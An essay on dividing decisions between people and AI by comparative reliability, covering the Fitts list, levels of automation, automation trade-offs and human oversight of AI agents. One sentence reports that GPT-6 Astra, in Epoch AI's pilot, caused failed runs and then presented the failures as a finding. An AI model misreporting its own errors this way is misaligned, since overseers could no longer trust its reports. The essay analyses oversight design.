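# Dividing Decisions Between Humans and AI by Comparative Reliability

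## What it means to divide decisions by reliability

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job people do and which parts machines do. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have treated it as a separate problem since 1951. AI models have made it harder because a model can now be more accurate than a trained person at some judgments in a job and less accurate at others.

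Checking whether an AI's sentences are true is a job of this kind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built a model to do this. It splits a sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotations, reasons from them, and rates first the claims and then the whole sentence. A person checking by hand follows much the same steps. After the rating, somebody deletes the sentence, publishes it, or uses the rating to train the next model.

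The job therefore contains several decision functions, meaning separable judgments within a larger task: finding the evidence, weighing it, giving a verdict and deciding what to do about the verdict. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at another. A model may take seconds to find a report that a person would need ten minutes to find, and then misread a table in it. The question "should AI do the fact-checking?" is too coarse to answer, because a publisher could sensibly leave the search to the model and the verdict to an editor.

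Human-factors research allocates functions between people and machines with several aims. *The generative paradox* (2026) lists performance, safety, workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The field first allocated functions using a general list of what people and machines each do better. Comparative reliability is a narrower and more measurable basis. It compares how often, and how badly, a person and a model err on the same cases of a given kind. Severity matters because a checker who passes a false sentence about a drug dose does more harm than one who flags a true sentence about a film's release date, but a plain count of errors treats the two alike. The cases must be the same because a specialist who receives only the difficult files will look worse than a model that receives everything.

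A level of automation describes how far a function has moved to the machine, on a scale from a person doing everything to a machine acting without telling anyone. In adaptive automation, the system itself shifts functions between person and machine during the work; if the person makes the shift, the system is called adaptable. A high level of automation need not mean that people lose control, so *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats automation and control separately. For example, a camera that sets its own focus and exposure still leaves the photographer to choose the picture.

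### The four basic arrangements

A person can give the verdict on a sentence without seeing any AI output, or the model can give it without human review. Under AI advice, a person decides after seeing the model's output, which might be a full verdict with reasons or only the web pages the model found. Under routing, each sentence goes to either the model or a person, and whichever receives it decides. A simple router keeps the model's rating where the model is confident and sends the remaining sentences to people.

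AI advice and routing both use a person and a model for the same job, but they fail in different ways. Advice can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting a model's wrong output where the person alone would have been right. For example, a person who would have correctly judged a sentence true may call it false because the model did. Routing keeps the person's judgment free of that influence, but nobody checks the cases the model decides, so its confident mistakes go uncorrected. Designers can also combine the two by sending the hard cases to people and giving them AI advice.

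The hope behind both arrangements is complementarity, meaning that people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding standard. Suppose a person is right on 70 sentences in 100, a model on 85, and the person with the model's advice on 80. The advice has helped the person a good deal, but the publisher would still have done better to use the model alone.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of how this can happen even to a careful person. The person and the model often draw on the same information. A person who overlooks the overlap, an error called "correlation neglect", gives the shared information too much weight by counting it twice. If the person makes this error, there is a threshold of AI capability above which the model alone outperforms both the unaided and the advised person. Where the overlap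 is severe, the model reaches this threshold as soon as it is better than the person. The proof concerns an idealised decision-maker. It also points to a remedy, since training or an interface that separates new information from old raises the threshold.

### Averages, shared mistakes and confidence

The decision-maker with the higher average accuracy may still be the worse choice for a particular case. Suppose that a model rates 90 of 100 sentences correctly and a person rates 80 correctly. Twenty of the sentences concern events of the past week, and the model gets 12 of those right while the person gets 16. On the other 80, the model gets 78 right and the person 64. Giving every sentence to the model yields 90 correct ratings, while giving the recent ones to the person and the rest to the model yields 94. This gain requires a way to identify the model's weak cases in advance, and here the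 date identifies them. Jain and colleagues found that the model's own confidence can serve this purpose. Their model was more accurate than the human raters overall but less accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low.

Similar averages can hide just as much. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked people and models 3,957 questions that come up in supervising AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Committees of three raters, recruited online, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The joint results, with two of the cells filled in by subtraction, are more informative than these averages.

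| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Committee wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The opportunity is the 12.7% of cases in which the person is right and the model wrong. The override risk is the 15.5% in which the model is right and the person wrong, so replacing the model's answer with the person's would introduce an error. A perfect router, which always picked a correct answer when either side had one, would add the 12.7% to the model's 65.3% accuracy and reach 78.0%. People supplied a relatively large share of the corrections in tasks about deception, while the model had the advantage in tasks about bias and fairness. These figures probably overstate the opportunity in everyday work, because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%.

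The bottom right-hand cell of the table reflects error correlation, the degree to which two judges go wrong on the same cases. Two proofreaders who learned from the same faulty style guide will miss the same errors, so hiring the second adds little. If the committee's mistakes were unrelated to Sonnet's, both would be wrong on about 13% of the questions (37.5% of 34.7%), but they were both wrong on 22%. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap with a coefficient that is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for identical ones. It was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

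A router usually has to rely on a model's confidence scores, whose quality depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the sentences it rates at 80% confidence. If a model is right on only 60% of them, a router that relies on the stated figure will leave it with cases that a person would have judged better. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every sentence 90% confidence and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for routing because they don't show which sentences are more likely to be wrong.

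The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling the models' confidence improved calibration across the pooled data without necessarily improving discrimination. This is to be expected because a rescaling that turns every 95 into a 75 and every 90 into a 70 doesn't change the order of the cases.

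### AI and human experts in late 2026

How much is left to divide between people and AI depends on where people still do better. In a July 2026 review of the evidence, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues concluded that AI had passed expert baselines on a growing set of tasks with clear limits, clear instructions and gradable answers. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same cases. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts with doctorates scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%; about a year later, a model scored 87.7%. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points, with days of computing and experts to translate the problems. In 2025, its systems scored 35 within the time limit for human contestants.

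A comparison of reliability depends heavily on which people the AI is compared with. In one comparison that Margondai and colleagues discuss, an AI system diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists working without search engines or colleagues to consult, on cases that a journal had chosen for their difficulty. Their average is a fair baseline for a doctor diagnosing a rare disease alone, but a poor one for a hospital.

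The most advanced AI capabilities have improved again since July. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

Margondai and colleagues also listed the areas where people kept a decisive advantage: long tasks that demand high reliability, novel problems, knowing when one is wrong, learning from little data, and physical action. They called the paper "a snapshot with a stated expiry", and parts of the list are now out of date.

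The case for a human advantage on unfamiliar problems has weakened the most. The review's main evidence for it was ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles on which leading systems scored under 5% in 2025. By December 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a score of 87.22 with an openly available model on four modest graphics processors. The successor test, ARC-AGI-3, has the player work through games without instructions. *Tycho* (2026) reports that the best verified score under standard conditions rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 81.2% by late November. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. Puzzles and games of this sort no longer support the claim that unfamiliar problems should be left to people.

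Humans' advantage on long tasks has narrowed to work that is hard to check, such as open-ended office work. A computer can check every line of a proof, even one that took thirty hours. Staff of the research group Epoch AI gave models their own regular tasks and graded the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that involve judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models, including the newest, still fell short of the employee standard. Epoch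 is one small organisation with its own house style, so the 65% should not be generalised to other offices. Its staff have handed over part of one function, making basic charts, because a model now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

The claim about knowing when one is wrong has weaker support than the review suggests. Its evidence on models dates from 2024 and early 2025. In newer data from Shi and colleagues, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, compared with 0.64 for the level of agreement within human committees. Those raters were not experts, and agreement in a committee differs from one specialist's sense of doubt. Still, anyone dividing up a job should no longer assume that the people doing it judge their own limits better than models do.

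People are still better than robots at physical action. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks in the figures that Margondai and colleagues cite. People also still learn language from far fewer words than models do, though this has little bearing on whether a person or a model is right about a given case.

Models can also be inconsistent on easy questions, a weakness the review did not single out. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*,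 Mollick (2026) describes the newest models as often expert but in places well behind people, with gaps that have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. This also makes it harder to write rules for allocating functions that account for those gaps.

### Feedback and approvals

The division matters especially when people train or supervise AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers that scored well. Human judgment also guides the filtering of training data, and people approve or refuse AI agents' actions. If raters regularly reward answers that look good but are false, training makes such answers more common, so the raters' mistakes affect more than the cases they judged. Shi and colleagues warn that people are fast becoming the least reliable part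 of this process, as models produce longer and more complex outputs for them to judge under time pressure.

Developers could hand the rating to a second model, which is cheaper and in many areas more accurate. The argument against doing so everywhere is that models tend to make the same mistakes. On the questions that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, a router that always chose the better of two models' answers would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.1 to 79.1% for one that always chose the better of a model's answer and a human committee's. Although the committees were slightly less accurate than the models, they were more useful as a second opinion because they caught more of what a model missed. The gap of three or four percentage points is an upper limit on what the human answers could add over a second model's, since no one has a router that always chooses correctly.

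## Lists of what people and machines do better

In March 1951 ten psychologists completed a report on the future of American air traffic control for the Air Navigation Development Board, a government body. The report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), proposed a long-range programme of research on pilots and controllers. To plan this research, the psychologists had to guess what work the future system would leave to people, so one chapter compares people with machines. The chapter's summary contains eleven statements, now known as the Fitts list after the report's editor, Paul Fitts. Researchers also call the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

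| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant facts | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
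| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and colleagues gave reasons for each entry. People recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, which no instrument of the time could do. A machine would try only the solutions its designer had planned for. Fitts and colleagues used "judgment" to mean drawing on experience that is similar but not identical to the present situation, as a controller does in an emergency unlike any earlier one. As an example of machines' greater speed, they noted that disoriented pilots who had just removed a blindfold took 1.55 seconds on average to start levelling the aircraft from their instruments, much longer than an automatic pilot would need.

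Fitts and colleagues were more careful about their list than later readers, who took it as a rule to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. They limited the comparison to "present-day machines", wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would do in future, and described some of their answers as little better than informed opinion. They also wanted human jobs to be active and interesting, which could be a reason to leave a person with a function that a machine performs better. They warned that people are poor monitors of automatic equipment, so automating a function and having a person watch over it may create a worse job than the original. They suggested that machines check people instead, as already happened on the railways, where staff kept the trains moving and automatic equipment guarded against collisions.

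In 1962, Fitts wrote that he had fallen into the "trap" of trying to make a list of what people and machines do better, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### A description or a rule

The list has nevertheless lasted, and in 2014 its best-known defenders, de Winter and Dodou, set out to explain why. They treat it as a scientific theory meant to explain which functions designers have automated, not to tell engineers what to automate next, and they judge it by the usual tests for a theory, such as plausibility, simplicity, fit with the evidence and range of application. They point out that in aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly gather data and carry out routine control, while people diagnose, plan and decide. The half-page list predicts that division fairly well, and more detailed models tend to apply to only one kind of system.

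This defence does not justify the way most people have used the list, which is to decide whether a person or a machine should perform a function. A theory of past decisions cannot settle that question, because past designers may have chosen badly. De Winter and Dodou also conceded that some of the eleven statements might no longer hold. The general tendency to automate a function once a machine does it better has lasted, but it is compatible with almost any entries in the two columns.

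### Objections to the comparison

In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in such lists were correct but objected to comparing people with machines at all. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe human work in terms that also fit a machine, such as speed, force or storage. Engineers can in principle build a machine that meets any such description and outperforms the person. The comparison therefore leads designers to leave people out of the system, whatever the list contains. Fitts had noticed the same problem, reasoning that if psychologists fully understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model that an engineer could use to build a machine that did the job at least as well.

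De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that it does not describe in mechanical terms. That reply was stronger when no machine had those abilities. A better reply is that we can measure a result without describing how anyone reached it. A hospital can check a doctor's diagnoses and a model's against later biopsies without knowing how either arrived at them, and the doctor may be more accurate. Modern AI also undermines the link that Jordan saw between describing a function and automating it, because developers can train models on examples to perform functions that nobody can describe exactly. People may still lose one function after another, but that would depend on the measurements and does not follow from comparing people with machines.

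Another objection is that the two columns leave out some functions. Price pointed out in 1985 that there are tasks neither people nor machines do well, and tasks both do equally well. Such ties can be common. On nearly 72% of the questions Shi and colleagues asked, the human committee and Sonnet were either both right or both wrong, so the choice between them made no difference to accuracy. When both are right, cost, speed or the quality of the remaining job can decide the choice, but when both are wrong, the organisation needs better information or a different task.

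*The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, by Price and Pulliam, describes a procedure developed for nuclear control rooms. The design team first assigns the functions that must go to either machines or people. Machines get those that regulations require them to perform, those in places too dangerous for people, and those that demand faster reactions than people have. People get the functions that involve forming a strategy, detecting patterns or deciding what an event means. This usually leaves a substantial part of the system that people or machines could run, alone or together, and the team allocates it on a best-choice basis. The team then checks whether people can do what the plan demands of them and whether an operator would accept the resulting job. If either check fails, the team revises the plan.

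Price and Pulliam had reason to want a procedure, because their company had studied recent US defence projects and found none in which designers had allocated functions systematically across the whole system, although regulations required it. They also found that most existing methods helped with psychomotor tasks, which combine perception and movement, but not with the cognitive tasks central to running a reactor or a spacecraft.

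De Winter and Dodou would answer Price that including every variable does not improve a theory, and that each added variable narrows its range. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain broad trends in automation, but it does not help a team decide whether a person or a machine should perform a function that either could perform.

For a designer, the most damaging objection to these lists comes from Dekker and Woods (2002). In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, they criticize the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a function and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask how to make people and automation "get along together". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, add that substitution generally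 works only when the parts of a system do not interact.

Their example is the computerised equipment that anaesthetic teams were given for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to work out a set-up routine. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, chose which channels a window would show and opened that window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it every time. A comparison of how well people and machines display blood pressure would not have counted this extra work.

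De Winter and Dodou disagree with Dekker and Woods, arguing that theories of cooperation are hard to test and do not help a designer decide whether to automate a particular function. They also point out that Fitts and colleagues themselves warned that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose skill at flying by hand. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the remaining work stays the same. Hollnagel and Dekker go too far in the other direction when they suggest that any interaction between the parts invalidates substitution. The degree of interaction varies. A calculator that replaces mental arithmetic in a tax office changes the remaining work much less than a system that drafts the whole assessment does. A designer can still compare person and machine function by function, as long as somebody then measures the whole job with the machine in place.

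### An experiment with a robot arm

In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) measured a whole job in this way. They asked 26 people to remove simulated damage from a surface, much as a worker might polish an aircraft fan blade. The damage appeared as black rectangles on a flat screen under a clear plate, and a robot arm held the tool. Pressing harder removed damage faster, up to a limit. Pressing where no damage remained created new damage, which counted as an error.

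Each participant tried four ways of dividing two functions, positioning the tool and applying force, between person and robot. According to the list, the person should position the tool because people are flexible, and the robot should apply the force because it is steady.

| Who positions the tool | Who applies force | Median time (seconds) | Median new damage (points) | Mean usefulness rating (−2 to 2) |
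|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 110.0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Person | Robot | 112.9 | 21 | 1.04 |
| Robot | Person | 109.3 | 12,368 | −0.01 |
| Robot | Robot | 90.7 | 5,269 | 0.66 |

The division that the list favours did far better than its opposite. It led to less new damage and less frustration, and participants rated it more useful. Mol and colleagues take this as support for Fitts's principle. But neither division beat the person working alone on speed or damage, though the robot's help with force made the job less tiring. The bottom row is weak evidence about robots in general, because the researchers tuned the robot to work near the limits of human performance and programmed it to make mistakes for the person to catch.

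The experiment also gives Dekker and Woods some support. The person applied the force both when working alone and when the robot chose the path, so a simple substitution should have left that part of the job unchanged. But median frustration rose from 24 to 66 on a 100-point scale. Mol and colleagues suggest that participants had to keep reacting to a movement they had not chosen. The median amount of new damage also rose, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

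This is weak evidence about who should make a judgment, because the screen always showed participants where the damage was and when it had gone, so they never had to decide what counted as damage. The spots were also the same size in every trial, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment or an editor ruling on a disputed claim faces varied cases and may not learn for months whether the decision was right. The result supports the entry in the machine column about applying force, but the entries about mental work need other evidence.

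### The human column in 2026

Doubts about the human column predate today's AI models. De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, reported that machines were already better at detection, perception and long-term memory in people's opinion. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* describes the list as "obviously out of date" and notes that specialists have not agreed on a replacement, perhaps because sensors and computers keep improving. Staff of the US nuclear regulator go further in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They write that new technologies, including AI, now rival or exceed people at some tasks once considered uniquely human, so the list may have no role in future allocation decisions.

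That verdict is general, and some entries remain more accurate than others. Five of the six entries in the human column involve more than raw detection, and the AI results in the previous section are relevant to all five.

In the 1951 report, inductive reasoning meant forming new principles from masses of data, and Fitts and colleagues wrote that nobody had built a machine that could do it. Developers now train every large AI model by having it extract regularities from masses of data. Models' scores have also risen sharply since 2025 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require the solver to infer a rule from only a few examples. The entry no longer holds as a general claim, though models still make inductive mistakes that a careful colleague would catch, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch AI's pilot experiment.

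People were thought to be better at improvising because it was believed that a machine could try only what its designer had planned. The ARC-AGI-3 games test this belief by requiring the player to discover both the goal and how to reach it, and GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person. People have therefore lost this advantage in on-screen tasks, but they keep it for now in physical work, since robots still fail at most household tasks.

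The advantage in recalling relevant facts has also shifted towards machines. An AI system outperformed physicians on difficult published cases, but the physicians had to rely on memory. This made the comparison quite a good test of recall, though a poor test of hospital medicine. A model can recall only what was in its training data or what it can find in sources it has access to, so a nurse who remembers how a patient reacted to a drug last year still has the advantage if nobody recorded the reaction.

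The human advantage in pattern perception has held up better. Most of the mistakes that models made on the easy questions from Kelly and colleagues were errors of visual perception. The best models usually perceived well enough on a single try but did noticeably worse when they had to answer every close variant of a question correctly. Fitts and colleagues used the dusty car as an example of recognising the same thing under slightly different conditions, which people still seem to do more dependably.

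The evidence on judgment is the least consistent. On Epoch AI's regular work, models fell short of the employee standard and did worse on tasks that called for judgment. Shi and colleagues' questions also called for judgment, but Sonnet slightly outperformed the human committees on them. Epoch's staff are specialists working to their own standard, while the committees were not experts. The two results are compatible, but a single entry for "judgment" in a list could not cover both.

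### Different cases within one ability

Updating every entry would not remove the difficulty. Shi and colleagues found people relatively strong on questions about deception and the model relatively strong on questions about fairness, although both kinds of question call for judgment. An organisation that assigns all judgment to either party will therefore give some cases to the worse judge. On these questions, a perfect router would have gained nearly 13 percentage points over Sonnet alone. A list captures none of that gain because it assigns every case of judgment to the same party, though no practical method would capture all of it.

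Assigning a whole ability to one party avoids any loss of accuracy only if that party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case the ability covers. Many machines of 1951 came close to meeting this condition. A calculating machine that added one column of figures correctly would add the next one correctly too, and Fitts and colleagues described machine output on routine work as far more uniform than a person's. Results on close variants of easy questions show that today's models often lack that uniformity. The old argument for giving routine work to machines therefore also needs checking, at least when the machine is an AI model and the work involves looking at pictures.

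A designer could respond by dividing the entries more finely, with one for judgments about deception, another for judgments about fairness, and so on. Each new entry would need its own measurements, taken with a particular model and a particular group of people, and repeated whenever the model changed. The list would then be a table of comparative reliability. Fitts and colleagues asked for something close to this in 1951, when they recommended research on how to compare people with "particular machines" at particular tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning note that Fitts and colleagues already saw the need for a research programme to produce the necessary data on human performance.

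## Stages and levels of automation

A list of strengths assigns each function either to a person or to a machine, but many arrangements fall between the two. A machine can recommend an action and leave the choice to a person, or it can act unless somebody stops it. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten such arrangements in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on remotely operated undersea equipment. Later researchers shortened the wording of this scale, which now usually runs as follows.

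| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
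| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The steps between levels are not equally important. If the person is away from the desk, the machine does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, although the two levels look similar. From level 7 upwards, the person can no longer prevent an action and can at best find out about it afterwards.

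The scale covers choosing and acting but not gathering the information behind the choice. A doctor who picks every treatment herself is at level 1, even if a machine has decided which test results she sees. To address this, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A navigation app collects traffic reports, predicts journey times and picks a route, but the driver turns the wheel, so automation is high in the first three stages and absent from the last. A dishwasher automates only the last stage, since a person notices that the plates are dirty and chooses the programme.

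### Choosing a level step by step

Parasuraman and colleagues also offered a procedure for choosing the levels. The designer proposes a level for each stage and considers how it would affect people's workload, situation awareness, complacency (failing to check a machine because it usually works) and loss of skill. After adjusting the levels, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful its errors would be, then adjusts the levels again and repeats the process. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues favoured high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, but no higher than level 4 for choosing an action unless the risk was low.

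The procedure might work as follows for an AI agent that maintains an online shop's software. The shop and its figures are invented. The agent reads error reports and server logs (acquiring), works out the cause of an error (analysing), writes a change to the code and judges it ready (choosing), and installs the change on the live site (acting). The team first proposes high automation at every stage, with level 7 for the last two, so the agent installs its changes and then tells the engineers what it did.

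The team tries this for a month. Workload falls because the engineers no longer read 300 error reports a day. To test situation awareness, the team leader interrupts the engineers without warning and asks what has changed on the site that week, and most of them can't answer. To test for complacency, she plants ten wrong diagnoses among the agent's reports, and the engineers notice two. To test for skill loss, she switches the agent off and times the engineers as they trace a fault, which takes them 50 minutes, compared with 30 before the trial.

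The procedure has no formula for weighing one benefit against three drawbacks, so the team must use its own judgment. The team lowers the automation of the choice of action to level 5, at which the agent installs a change only if an engineer approves. It also has the agent show the log entries behind each diagnosis and gives every tenth fault to an engineer to solve unaided. In a second trial, the engineers notice seven of the ten planted errors, but reviewing the changes takes each of them an hour a day.

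Next the team considers reliability and the consequences of errors. One in 200 of the agent's page layout changes goes wrong, and an engineer can reverse it within a minute. One in 25 of its payment code changes goes wrong, and the error could charge thousands of customers twice before anyone noticed. The team returns layout changes to level 7 and lowers payment changes to level 4, so an engineer has to install each payment change and watch the first orders go through. This alters the engineers' workload again, and engineers with a long queue of approvals can start approving changes without checking them, so the team repeats the human tests. It will have to repeat the whole process when the agent's developer replaces the underlying model.

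The team knows how often the agent breaks the payment code, but not how often its engineers would break it on the same changes. If engineers working alone break it once in 15 changes, handing the payment code back to them entirely would cause more double charges. The procedure uses the automation's reliability as a criterion but has no separate step for measuring the person's, so a team that wants to divide decisions by comparative reliability has to add one.

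### Better routine work, worse recovery

The procedure is based on the assumption that higher levels can leave people less able to cope when something goes wrong. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this assumption in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation on the same task. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level within a stage or took over a later stage. They expected more automation to improve routine performance but worsen performance after a failure. They called this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

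Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and by results, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means that the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 that it fell with every increase, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

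| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. But the results for workload and situation awareness were mixed, and in two experiments situation awareness improved with more automation. Because the scores come from rankings, they show how consistently performance changed but not by how much.

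The best-known conclusion Onnasch and colleagues drew in the meta-analysis is that people are much more vulnerable to automation failures when the system goes beyond analysing information and chooses actions for them. They based this on six experiments in which some versions of the system only helped people understand the situation, while others also selected or carried out an action. The score across these experiments was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They advised designers who worry about such failures to keep people involved in choosing and acting.

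The advice is plausible, but the −0.90 has a narrow basis. Only two of the six experiments supplied a figure for performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. The kind of failure matters too. In these tests, the automation stopped working and people had to take over by hand. An AI model more often fails by producing a wrong answer that looks like its right ones, so people don't know they need to take over. The meta-analysis included cases in which people followed bad advice, but only as signs of poor situation awareness, not as a separate result.

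### Professional operators

Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubted that the results would apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they examined the other four experiments and found little sign of the trade-off. In one, which tested air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no consistent relation with any of the six measures. However, few of the four measured performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues also cited one of the four, Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots, as an example of better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed.

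*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then reported a direct test. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, using a computerised system that guided them through test procedures for pressure-relief valves. Each crew worked by hand and with three degrees of automation, and in every scenario a valve failed to close. With more automation, the crews handled the fault no worse, their workload did not fall, and their situation awareness rose.

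Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the valve had failed, not the automation. A system that guides people through a procedure might well help them with a broken valve while the system still works, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the guidance disappears or is wrong. The researchers also objected that the measure of awareness was based on how important operators thought various readings were, not on whether they knew what the readings currently showed. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a difference, and the experiment did not measure routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off.

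Their other objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own ratings. Figures in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, support this. The difference in situation awareness was borderline significant (p = 0.05). The operators' ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop differed much more clearly between levels, and in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts. The crews therefore felt a problem that did not show up in their performance.

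The slides also describe an exploratory study from 2009, in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power and operators stepped in when something failed. Experts searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the process and found 17 probable cases. After examining them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The study had no condition with less automation, though, so it can't show how the same operators would have performed if they had done more of the work themselves.

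Wickens and colleagues called the question of complex workplaces open, which seems right. The experiments with students mostly tested what happens when automation stops, while the nuclear crews dealt with a fault in the plant and had working automation. Software engineers face both situations, since a website may fail while the agent still works, or the agent may cause the failure. The results from the nuclear crews are a reason for hope when the agent still works, but they are little evidence about failures the agent causes.

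### What a level leaves out

Some practitioners have tried levels and abandoned them. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US report on flight automation that found several airlines had defined levels for their pilots and later dropped them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions separately and in many combinations, which do not form a single scale from less to more automation. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on oil drilling asked whether anyone in the audience found levels useful, nobody said yes. The car industry has kept its levels of driving automation, but its standard leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both help to control the car.

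Even experts can find it hard to identify a job's level of automation. In 1998, process experts and an engineer sorted six nuclear plant scenarios by degree of automation for an experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the sorting against records of how often and how long the plant's automatic devices were active. Different ways of counting gave different answers and could justify almost any classification. One reason is that the amount of automation depended on what was happening in the plant, so nobody could separate the level from the task.

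In 2018, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich made a more basic criticism. They argued that levels describe who does what but hide how the parties depend on each other. In the online shop, an agent at level 5 might show an engineer a short description of a change and a button marked "approve". It might instead show the log entries, the test results and any uncertainty in the diagnosis, and let the engineer edit the code. Both designs are level 5, but the engineer is much more likely to catch a mistake with the second.

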